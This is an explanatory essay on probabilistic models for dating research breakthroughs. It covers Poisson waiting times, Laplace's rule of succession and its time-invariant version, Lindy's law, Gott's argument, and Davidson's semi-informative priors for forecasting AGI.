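# Modelling when research breakthroughs arrive: Laplace priors, falling discovery rates and forecasts of transformative AI

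## Breakthroughs as random events: rates, waiting times and priors

Most technology forecasts extend a trend. For example, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and a forecaster who expects that growth to last can project when it will reach a given level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites this figure but notes that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. When an advance depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, forecasters have no measure of partial progress to extrapolate.

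Forecasters who want to date a breakthrough treat its arrival as a chance event. They estimate a rate from how often similar discoveries have come in the past, then use it to work out how long the next one is likely to take. Seismologists do much the same with earthquakes. The probability represents the forecaster's ignorance about which line of work will succeed and how close anyone is to it, so the method doesn't require research itself to be random. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, counts the years of AI research so far as trials that might have produced human-level AI and did not. Davidson grants that this is not literally true but defends it as a workable approximation.

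### What counts as a breakthrough, and whether AI needs another

A breakthrough is a discovery that makes possible something that more effort on existing methods would not have achieved. People draw up different lists of breakthroughs because nobody observes what would have happened without each discovery. Scott Alexander's May 2026 blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, lists these landmarks on the way to today's large language models (the systems behind chatbots): neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024.

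The estimated rate depends heavily on which advances count as breakthroughs. Alexander's list has three further entries in the sixteen years since deep learning took off, which by simple division is about 0.19 a year. A stricter judge might count only the transformer, the network design on which language models run, and the rate would then be about 0.06 a year, a third as high.

Most of these forecasts try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Definitions vary here too. Sarma and colleagues require only that AI can do most economically valuable work, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Wording alone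 can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. That effect can come years after the AI capability behind it. In American manufacturing, the gains from electricity took two to four decades to appear across the sector after adoption began. A model of breakthroughs estimates when the capability will arrive, so a forecaster who wants to date the transformation has to add a lag for deployment or argue that there will be none.

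Sarma and colleagues say that whether AGI needs another breakthrough is arguably the central disagreement in the field. Some people expect existing methods to reach AGI with more computing power, more data and small improvements. Their best evidence is that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for the laws to fail at the next one. Among the sceptics, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun holds that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. A stronger sceptical view is that current systems could not even invent their own successors, so people would have to find the missing idea.

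Forecasters who extend trends have moved their dates closer during 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They were reacting to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical speed, mostly because of AI itself. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites contrary evidence from OpenAI's internal data on real work. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly than the well-known extrapolations predict. But these data concern the trend's speed, which doesn't determine whether the trend can reach such AI without a new idea.

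AGI could arrive soon even if it needs another breakthrough. Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, yet in April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as problems that researchers had still to solve. Alexander argues more generally on Astral Codex Ten that needing a new paradigm doesn't imply that AGI is far off, because the wait for one is uncertain and might be short. His rule of thumb, which takes the nine years since the transformer as a guide to the wait for an equally important advance, gives a 25% chance of one within three years. The rule is debatable, but I think it is hard to dispute that sceptics should give a probability distribution over the wait instead of just saying "not soon".

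### Rates and waiting times

The simplest such distribution comes from the Poisson process, a model in which events arrive independently at a given rate. Independence means that, once the rate is known, the timing of past events does not help predict when the next one will arrive. The rate, usually written λ, is called the discovery rate or hazard rate. It is the chance per unit of time that the next breakthrough arrives, given that it has not arrived yet.

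Take λ = 0.1 a year, or one breakthrough per decade on average. To find the chance of a long wait, cut each year into n short slices and give each slice a chance of λ/n of containing the breakthrough. The chance that t years pass with nothing is then (1 − λ/n) multiplied by itself nt times. As the slices shrink, this product approaches

P(still waiting after t years) = e^(−λt).

This is the exponential distribution of waiting times. After ten years the exponent is −1, so the chance of still waiting is 37% and the chance that the breakthrough has come is 63%. The chance is below 100% even though the average rate is one per decade, because 26% of decades have two or more breakthroughs and others have none.

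The median wait is the time at which e^(−λt) reaches one half, which is ln 2 / λ, or 6.9 years. The mean wait is 1/λ, or 10 years, which is longer than the median because the distribution has a long tail. A quarter of waits end within 2.9 years, and one in ten lasts more than 23 years.

If a needed breakthrough arrives at a constant rate, the most likely single year for it is always the next one. In this example, the chance is 9.5% for the next year and 3.9% for the tenth year from now. The forecast therefore has no peak some years out, though people often expect one because they imagine the field needs time to find the breakthrough. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *to what extent is your agi timeline bimodal or otherwise* made the same point, writing "It could've happened yesterday."

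The 6.9 years are also a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that the half-life is the median remaining wait from any starting point. If ten years pass without a breakthrough, the median remaining wait is still 6.9 years, so a long wait makes a breakthrough neither more nor less likely to come soon. Only the exponential distribution has this property, called memorylessness.

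A constant rate is an assumption, and data can count against it. Ord's essay tests this assumption in a different setting, using METR's measurements of how often AI agents complete tasks of various lengths, where length is the time a task takes a human. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of task length, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the noise. A constant rate fitted the human results less well. Humans succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

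Ord offers two explanations. People may be better at recovering from their mistakes. Or each person may have a constant failure rate that differs from other people's, in which case those with high rates drop out early and the curve for the whole group falls more slowly than any exponential. The second explanation matters for breakthroughs because a forecaster who does not know the discovery rate has to average over possible rates, just as Ord's group curve averages over people with different rates.

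Independence is also a questionable assumption. It fits a field in which many groups make many attempts, each with a small chance of success, but fits badly where one discovery enables the next. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study such dependence in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, using a model in which each improvement to AI arrives after an exponential wait and speeds up the arrival of the next. They present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and warn that what counts as one "idea" is a modelling choice. If an idea consists of several steps, each with its own exponential wait, the total wait is generally neither exponential nor memoryless. A forecaster who defines "breakthrough" coarsely therefore cannot just lower the rate and keep the same formula.

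### Priors and posteriors

The discussion so far assumed a known rate, but in practice nobody knows it, so a forecaster has to spread belief over many possible values. A prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster calculates the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of the observed evidence if that value were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

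A forecaster starts out thinking it equally likely that a problem is fairly tractable, with a breakthrough rate of 0.1 a year, or hard, with a rate of 0.01. Twenty years then pass without success. The chance of this is e^(−2), or 14%, if the problem is tractable and e^(−0.2), or 82%, if it is hard. After updating, the forecaster gives the tractable hypothesis a probability of 14% (the match with the earlier 14% is a coincidence) and the hard one 86%. The expected rate falls from 0.055 a year to 0.023, and the chance of a breakthrough in the next decade falls from 36% to 17%, even though the problem's difficulty hasn't changed.

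With two hypotheses, the prior is easy to state and to challenge. Someone who had begun with 90% on the tractable rate would still give it about 60% after the same twenty years. When many breakthroughs have been recorded, the evidence outweighs such differences. For an event that has never happened, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so most of the argument in this field is about priors.

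Forecasters of breakthroughs most often start from the prior behind Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. As Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, the rule starts from a uniform prior on the chance of success per trial, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally credible at first, and each failure then lowers the estimate for the next trial. The rule does not use the double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle and an exponential tail on either side, but statisticians usually call that the "Laplace distribution" and may well think of it when they hear "Laplacian prior".

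### Three meanings of "decay"

Discussions of breakthroughs use the word "decay" for three different things, which causes much confusion. The table below compares them, using the rates from the examples above. Depletion is the fall in the discovery rate that happens because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In its row, the rate starts at 0.1 a year and halves every ten years.

| Assumption | What decays | Chance that the wait exceeds 20 years | Chance of success in the first 10 years | Chance in the next 10 years, after 20 without success |
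|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, known rate of 0.1 | The chance of still waiting | 14% | 63% | 63% |
| Depletion | The rate itself | 34% | 51% | 17% |
| Constant but unknown rate, 0.1 or 0.01 | The forecaster's estimate of the rate | 48% | 36% | 17% |

In the top row, the probability that the breakthrough has not yet happened decays exponentially. The chance that it arrives in the next decade stays at 63% however long researchers have already waited, so the decay does not mean that the breakthrough becomes less likely each year.

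Depletion lowers the true rate of discovery, because the remaining discoveries are harder than the ones already made. Even a forecaster who always knew the rate exactly would see it fall. A forecaster's estimate of the rate can also fall when nothing in the field has changed, as long as the prior gave real weight to the possibility that the problem was hard. In that case, a forecaster who learned the true rate from another source would stop revising the estimate, however many more years passed.

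After twenty years without a breakthrough, the two lower rows give the same 17% chance of one in the next decade. I chose the numbers for simplicity and the match is a coincidence, but a forecaster really can't tell from a single long wait whether discoveries are running out or were always rare. That requires a record of many breakthroughs, to see whether the gaps between them lengthen as the easy ones are made. Even that record can mislead if the number of people searching has grown, because extra effort can hold the gaps steady while each discovery gets harder to make.

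## Laplace's rule of succession for events in continuous time

The best-known example of the rule of succession is a bet on the sunrise. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1902, translated from the 1814 original) supposed that the sun had risen every day for five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days. He concluded that someone who knew only this should bet 1,826,214 to one that it would rise tomorrow.

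An urn that holds two balls, each black or white, illustrates Laplace's method. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again and gets white both times. This result was certain if both balls are white and had a probability of 1/4 if only one is. Laplace gives the two cases equal weight before the draws, so their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5, and the probability that a third draw is white is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

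For the sunrise, the unknown is the chance p that the sun rises on any given day, and the prior on p is uniform. If S of T trials succeed, the probability of that record is proportional to p^S (1 − p)^(T−S). Because the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p over this posterior:

∫ p^(S+1) (1 − p)^(T−S) dp / ∫ p^S (1 − p)^(T−S) dp = (S + 1)/(T + 2).

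A forecaster gets the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then dividing the number of successes by the number of trials. An event that has never happened therefore has a probability above zero.

Laplace added that these odds are "incomparably greater" for a person who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule suits people who know only the record of past events, and forecasters of research usually know more than that.

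### The choice of trial

For sunrises, the obvious trial is a day, but an earthquake or a discovery can happen at any moment, so the forecaster has to choose what counts as one trial, and the forecast depends on that choice. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate this with two fictional seismologists, Ada and Byron, who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake and want to estimate the chance that the next ten years will also pass without one.

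Ada treats the decade as one trial with no successes. The chance of an earthquake in the next trial is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), so she gives another quiet decade a probability of 2/3. Byron uses years. He has ten trials without a success, which makes the chance of a quiet eleventh year 11/12. If that year is quiet he has eleven such trials, and the chance for the twelfth is 12/13. Multiplying ten of these fractions, he gets

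11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or 52%.

If a decade is divided into N trials, the probability is (N + 1)/(2N + 1). Monthly trials give 50.2%, and the probability approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter.

Ada and Byron have seen the same ten years, so their disagreement must come from their priors. A uniform prior gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long the trial is, so someone who used days would have started with a 50% chance of an earthquake tomorrow. Before looking at any data, Ada would have given a decade without an earthquake a probability of 1/2, Byron 1/11, and a colleague who used months 1/121.

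### A prior that does not depend on the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil fix this problem by dropping trials. They model the events as a Poisson process with an unknown rate λ and look for a prior on λ that gives the same forecast whichever unit of time is used.

This requirement settles the shape of the prior. Suppose one forecaster measures λ per year and another uses a unit c times as long, so that a rate of λ for the first is a rate of cλ for the second. Both want to use the same function f as their prior. They agree about the same physical rates only if

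f(λ) = c f(cλ) for every c.

Setting λ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so f must be proportional to 1/λ. This scale-invariant prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, so a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 a year is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1.

There are infinitely many orders of magnitude, so the weights add up to infinity and can't be probabilities. Statisticians call such a prior improper, but they still use it when the evidence rules out enough of the extremes so that the posterior has a finite total.

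The evidence is S events in T years. In a Poisson process, each event contributes a factor of λ to the probability of the record, and each gap of length g contributes e^(−λg). The gaps add up to T, so the whole record contributes λ^S e^(−λT). Multiplying by the prior gives a posterior proportional to

λ^(S−1) e^(−λT).

This is the Gamma distribution with shape S and inverse scale T. Its mean is S/T, the historical frequency, and its standard deviation is the mean divided by √S, so after four events the standard deviation is still half the mean.

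If the rate were known, the chance of no event in the next t years would be e^(−λt). The forecaster has to average this over the posterior:

∫ λ^(S−1) e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ / ∫ λ^(S−1) e^(−λT) dλ.

Substituting u = λ(T + t) in the upper integral and u = λT in the lower one leaves the same integral in both places, multiplied by (T + t)^(−S) above and T^(−S) below. What remains is

P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−S).

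Only the ratio t/T appears, so Ada and Byron would now agree.

Uncertainty about the rate makes long waits more likely. Three events in 30 years suggest a rate of 0.1 a year. If that rate were certain, the chance of another 30 years without an event would be 5%, but the formula gives 12.5%. Thirty events in 300 years suggest the same rate, and with ten times the evidence the formula gives 5.7%.

### The virtual success

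The formula fails when no event has happened yet (S = 0). It then gives a 100% chance that none ever will, because the posterior still has infinite weight on rates close to zero. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event to the count, which they call a virtual success. The chance of no event in the next t years becomes (1 + t/T)^(−1), or T/(T + t).

Sevilla and Erdil reach this result in two ways. The first applies the ordinary Laplace rule to ever shorter trials, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. If the T quiet years contain N trials, the chance of t more quiet years is (N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1), which tends to T/(T + t) as N grows. Setting t = T gives the limit of 1/2 in the seismologists' problem. The second uses a weak version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours hypotheses with short computer programs. They consider only programs that print some number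 k of zeros and then ones forever, and give each a prior weight of about 1/k². After N zeros, the chance of at least N more is one half.

Adding a virtual success multiplies the prior by λ, which turns the scale-invariant prior 1/λ into one that is flat over rates. This is a strong assumption about an event nobody has yet seen, because it gives a rate between 5.00 and 5.01 a year as much weight as a rate between 0 and 0.01.

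Using the virtual success only when S = 0 would give the same forecast after no events as after one. Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by recommending it in every case, so that the time-invariant Laplace rule becomes

P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−(S+1)).

This holds if the forecaster fixed the observation window without looking at the events. Often the window starts with the first known event, because nobody knows how long people kept reliable records before it. Such a window was bound to contain that event, so the event carries no information about the rate, and the forecaster shouldn't count it.

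Sevilla and Erdil use the example of pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. Wikipedia's list had three, starting with the Antonine Plague in the second century. Leaving out the first and adding the virtual success gives an exponent of −3. With a window of about 1,860 years, the chance of another such pandemic within a century is 15%. Counting the first plague would raise it to 19%.

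### Earthquakes in Chile

Sevilla and Erdil apply the method to earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. In mid-2022, they set out to estimate the chance of another before 2030, about 7.5 years ahead. The last three had come in February 2010, April 2014 and September 2015. The window starts with the 2010 earthquake. The gaps between the three round to four years and one year, and about seven years had passed since the last, so the window is twelve years long.

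The two later earthquakes and the three gaps contribute a factor of λ² e^(−12λ) to the likelihood. With the scale-invariant prior, the posterior is proportional to λ e^(−12λ). The chance of no earthquake before 2030 is then (12/19.5)², or 38%, so the chance of at least one is 62%.

This calculation leaves out the virtual success, an imaginary extra earthquake, although Sevilla and Erdil generally advise including it. Including it changes the exponent from 2 to 3 and the answer from 62% to 77%. The ordinary Laplace rule with monthly trials gives 76%, so the virtual success accounts for nearly all of the difference between that rule and the scale-invariant answer of 62%. The table below shows the effect of including the virtual success for records of different lengths.

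| Record used | Window | Earthquakes after the first | Chance of another before 2030, no virtual success | With virtual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last earthquake only | 7 years | 0 | no usable answer | 52% |
| Last three | 12 years | 2 | 62% | 77% |
| Last fourteen, since 1906 | 116.5 years | 13 | 56% | 58% |

The choice hardly matters with fourteen earthquakes. Lists of breakthroughs in a single field usually have closer to the number of events in the middle row, so a forecaster using them should report both figures. If an event has never happened, the forecast depends entirely on the virtual success.

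### Lindy's law and the long tail

After T years with no events, the chance that the wait lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t). This is one half when t equals T, so after twenty years without a breakthrough, the median remaining wait is twenty years. Scott Alexander's 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years is 1 − T/(T + t), with T = 9 and t = 3.

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that the median remaining wait equals the time already waited. Ord (2023) writes in *The Lindy Effect* that the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot introduced the name in 1982, after an anecdote by Albert Goldman about comedians' careers, and that Nassim Taleb later developed the idea. Mandelbrot's version was about the mean, not the median, and Ord shows that the two versions cannot both hold. If the mean remaining wait always equals the elapsed time T, the chance of still waiting after a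 further time t is (T/(T + t))², and the median remaining wait is only 0.41 T. The time-invariant rule gives this curve after one event in a fixed window, and the median version's curve after none.

A quarter of the waits end within T/3, and another quarter last longer than 3T. The mean wait is infinite. It equals the chance of still waiting, summed over all future years. The sum is 4.6T up to 100T and 6.9T up to 1,000T, and every further tenfold extension adds another 2.3T, without limit. The mean is useless as a forecast because it depends entirely on waits far longer than any on record, but an infinite mean does not imply that anyone expects to wait for ever. Ord advises caution even with extreme percentiles.

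An exponential wait with the same median looks quite different at both ends. The table assumes that twenty years have passed without an event.

| | Time-invariant rule, no events so far | Exponential wait, known rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event in the next year | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| A quarter of waits end within | 6.7 years | 8.3 years |
| Half end within | 20 years | 20 years |
| Three quarters end within | 60 years | 40 years |
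| Nine tenths end within | 180 years | 66 years |
| Mean wait | infinite | 29 years |
| Median remaining wait after 20 more quiet years | 40 years | 20 years |

The time-invariant rule puts more probability on both the next few years and the next few centuries, because the forecaster averages over high rates, which would bring the event soon, and low rates, which could delay it almost indefinitely.

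The forecaster's estimate of the annual chance falls in proportion to 1/T as the wait T grows, even though the true rate is constant. Ord starts from a proper prior that is flat between zero and a maximum rate K, and finds that the Lindy pattern appears once the wait is much longer than 1/K.

Ord also shows how much of the pattern remains when the true rate changes over time. If the rate rises as a power of time and only its scale is unknown, the long tail remains but is thinner. For example, if the rate grows in proportion to time, the median remaining wait is 0.41 times the time elapsed. If the rate grows exponentially, the long tail disappears. The tail also fades if the forecaster is certain that the rate exceeds some minimum, so someone who is sure that a breakthrough comes at least once a century on average shouldn't use Lindy's law to predict a wait of a thousand years.

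### Gott's argument from a random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning rates. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) retells how Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's existence. A quarter of the way through the Wall's life, its future is three times as long as its past, and three-quarters of the way through, its future is a third as long as its past. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

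More generally, if the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's lifetime, the chance that the future lasts at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). Setting Y = t/T gives the time-invariant rule for S = 0. Sevilla and Erdil remark in a footnote that adding a virtual success has the same effect as assuming the observer arrived at a random time.

The assumption is harder to justify than it looks. Caves accepts Gott's reasoning for an observer who knows that something is in progress but not how old it is, but Gott knew the Wall's age. An observer who knows the age should take their prior over total lifetimes, rule out those shorter than the present age and rescale the rest. Arriving at a random moment doesn't change this result, because two effects cancel exactly. A thing with a longer life is less likely to be found at any particular age, since it could have been found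 at more other ages, but a random visitor is more likely to arrive while it exists.

Gott's formula can still be right, but only if the prior probability density of a total lifetime L is proportional to 1/L². The flat prior over rates implies this distribution, and so does the 1/k² weighting in Sevilla and Erdil's Solomonoff argument. The derivations therefore agree because they share an assumption, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the rule.

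Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, concludes that the prior is reasonable only if the observer cannot identify any time scale for the phenomenon. In 1999, to test Gott's confidence in his rule, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50% chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, and by the middle of 2008 all six dogs had died.

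On the day Gott's 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays were running on and off Broadway. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95% intervals, and that about 94% of 313 world leaders also left power within theirs. These results are weak evidence about forecasts for individual cases. The intervals are very wide, and the one for the musical *Cats* ran from 100 more days to 415 more years. Ord also proves that, for any population, if one uses present age to estimate remaining life throughout every member's life, the estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time. This holds even for humans, although present age is a terrible way to estimate how long a particular person has left.

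Forecasters know much less about how long research problems usually stay unsolved than about how long dogs live, so Gott's prior is easier to defend for breakthroughs. But how long comparable problems took to solve is evidence about the time scale, and a forecaster who has that evidence no longer meets Caves's condition.

### Where the rule is too aggressive

Sevilla and Erdil warn that the virtual success makes the rule too aggressive when little time has passed and there is reason to expect a long wait. For example, if researchers have worked on a problem for a month without success, the rule gives them a 92% chance of solving it within the next year. Sevilla and Erdil say that the rule is unsuitable whenever the forecast period is much longer than the period observed. The ordinary Laplace rule has the same fault, which one contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Limitations of Laplace's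 rule of succession* traces to the 50% chance of success it assigns to the first trial.

The excess can persist for a long time. Suppose a problem has resisted twenty years of work, and a forecaster has good reason to think that such problems are solved at most once a century on average. If the forecaster spreads belief evenly over rates from zero to 0.01 a year, the chance of a solution in the next twenty years is 9%. The time-invariant rule gives 50%, because it puts most of its weight on rates that the forecaster had already excluded. Twenty years without a solution are weak evidence about rates this low. It would take about 500 years without a solution for the two methods to nearly agree on the chance of one in the next 500.

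Sevilla and Erdil recommend putting such knowledge into the prior when it exists. Davidson does this for AGI by directly choosing the chance of success in the first year of research.

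## Davidson's semi-informative priors for the date of AGI

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since at least 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By the end of 2020 they had gone 64 years without success. Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving begins by applying Laplace's rule to this record, with each year as one trial. The chance of success in 2021 is then 1/66, and the chance that researchers fail in every year up to and including 2036 is

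65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or 80%.

Laplace's rule therefore gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. The time-invariant rule gives 1 − 64/80, which is also 20%.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, applies the rule to the people at Dartmouth, who would have had to give AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The 64 years of failure since then don't fully correct for the high starting point. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. The rule ignores the fact that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, which people already knew in 1956.

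Davidson keeps Laplace's method but chooses the starting point using common sense and the history of other technologies, so he calls his prior "semi-informative". He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned each year only how much effort is going into AI research and that AGI does not exist yet. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published the report in March 2021, so its numbers are what such a person might have believed at the end of 2020.

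### The four inputs

A forecaster using this method must choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success in the first year (or other unit) of effort. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly failures lower the chance of success in later trials. The start time is the date from which failures count as evidence, and the trial definition sets what counts as one attempt. Laplace's rule for AGI is the special case in which f is 1/2, v is 1, the start is 1956 and the trials are years.

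Laplace's uniform prior on the chance p of success per trial belongs to a family called the beta distributions, which are proportional to p^(v−1) (1 − p)^(w−1). Here v and w are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures that the forecaster adds to the record before the first real trial. The average of p under this prior is v/(v + w), so this is f. After n real failures the forecaster adds n to w, and the chance that the next trial succeeds becomes

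v/(v + w + n) = 1/(1/f + n/v).

Davidson's central values are f = 1/300 and v = 1. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failure in all sixteen years to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, or 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI. More generally, when v is 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(1/f − 1 + n + m).

The fall from 20% to 4% comes entirely from the lower f. In 1956, the same forecaster would have given the first sixteen years of research a 5.1% chance of success. The 64 years of failure since then have lowered the sixteen-year chance by less than one percentage point, because starting with f = 1/300 has the same effect as adding 299 imaginary failures to the record. The median remaining wait at the end of 2020 is 363 years, compared with 65 under Laplace's rule.

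Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it won't be built soon. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5% must either have other evidence or have believed, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The choice of v matters less. Setting v to 1 makes f easy to interpret, because there is then an even chance of success within the first 1/f − 1 trials. If f is 1/100 and v is 0.1, fifty failures cut the annual chance of success to 1/600, even though a run of fifty failures is unsurprising when each year has a 1% chance of success. With the same f and v = 10, a hundred failures lower the annual chance only to 1/110. Davidson finds the first cut too large and the second too small, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. At f = 1/300, using 0.5 rather than 1 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2%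 to 3.6%. A larger v would suit a project that closely resembles many others of similar difficulty, a point Davidson credits to the reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. As v grows without limit, failures stop affecting the forecast, and the model becomes one with a constant, known rate.

The start time has a modest effect too, as long as f is low. One could argue for 2000, because around then a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. This raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8% if f is 1/300, and from 8.9% to 12% if f is 1/100. One could also argue for 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year since 5000 BC counts equally, the forecast falls to about 0.2%. Because technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world, Davidson instead weights each year by population, economic growth or technological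 progress, so the seven thousand years before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 trials. With these weights, even Laplace's f of 1/2 gives a forecast of 5% to 7% for 2036.

### Comparisons with other technologies

The first-trial probability, f, is both the most important input and the hardest to choose. Davidson infers it from how long comparable achievements have taken.

Davidson puts the most trust in a comparison with ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his conservative estimate is a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to f = 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within fifty years, or f = 1/50. He considers values below 1/3000 hard to justify, because they give a serious field less than about a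 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims in a hundred years.

Other comparisons set upper limits on f. By Davidson's count, scientific fields in 2020 were trying to build about ten transformative technologies. A high f for each would imply that such technologies arrive frequently. He expects fewer than one every twenty years, which suggests an f below 1/100. He also considers how often any technology has transformed work and society. If this has happened twice, and the chance each year is proportional to that year's technological progress, f should be below 1/130, because AGI is less likely than a transformative technology of any kind. Finally, mathematicians have solved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1/170 per conjecture per year. Davidson has better data for conjectures than for his other comparisons, but he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI.

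He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. This range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

Davidson also argues against high values of f without relying on any comparison. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. With f = 1/10, 64 failures in a row had only a 12% chance of happening if AGI is possible, so by 2020 the forecaster should be 67% confident that it is impossible. With f = 1/300, the forecaster should be only 23% confident. Davidson finds the jump to 67% implausible and takes it as a strong reason to keep f below 1/20.

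### Trials measured by research effort

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computing power than a year in 1960, so it should arguably count for more. Davidson nonetheless rejects the obvious remedy of treating each researcher-year (one year of work by one researcher) as a trial. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, each year adds a constant fraction to all the work done so far, and after many failures the chance of success next year depends only on that fraction. After a thousand years of failure, a forecaster would give the next year the same chance of success as after a hundred. The rule also concentrates the probability around a particular date, which makes little sense for someone who has no idea how hard AGI is.

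Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He justifies this with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of current research. If φ is less than 1, dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson also assumes that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This suits a forecaster who can't say whether AGI needs a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million. They should find doubling from one million to two million about as promising as doubling from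 ten million to twenty million.

To choose f for these trials, Davidson reasons that the switch from years to researcher-years shouldn't change the forecast for a field that grows at a typical rate. He takes 4.3% a year as typical, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about that much a year over two decades. A field growing at 11% gets through about 2.5 times as many trials a year as one growing at 4.3%. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 typical years and the next sixteen as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

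40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

Growth in the number of researchers can't continue for ever, and once it stops, each further 1% increase takes longer than the last. If researcher numbers grow at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then level off, this rule gives a 41% chance that AGI takes more than a million years.

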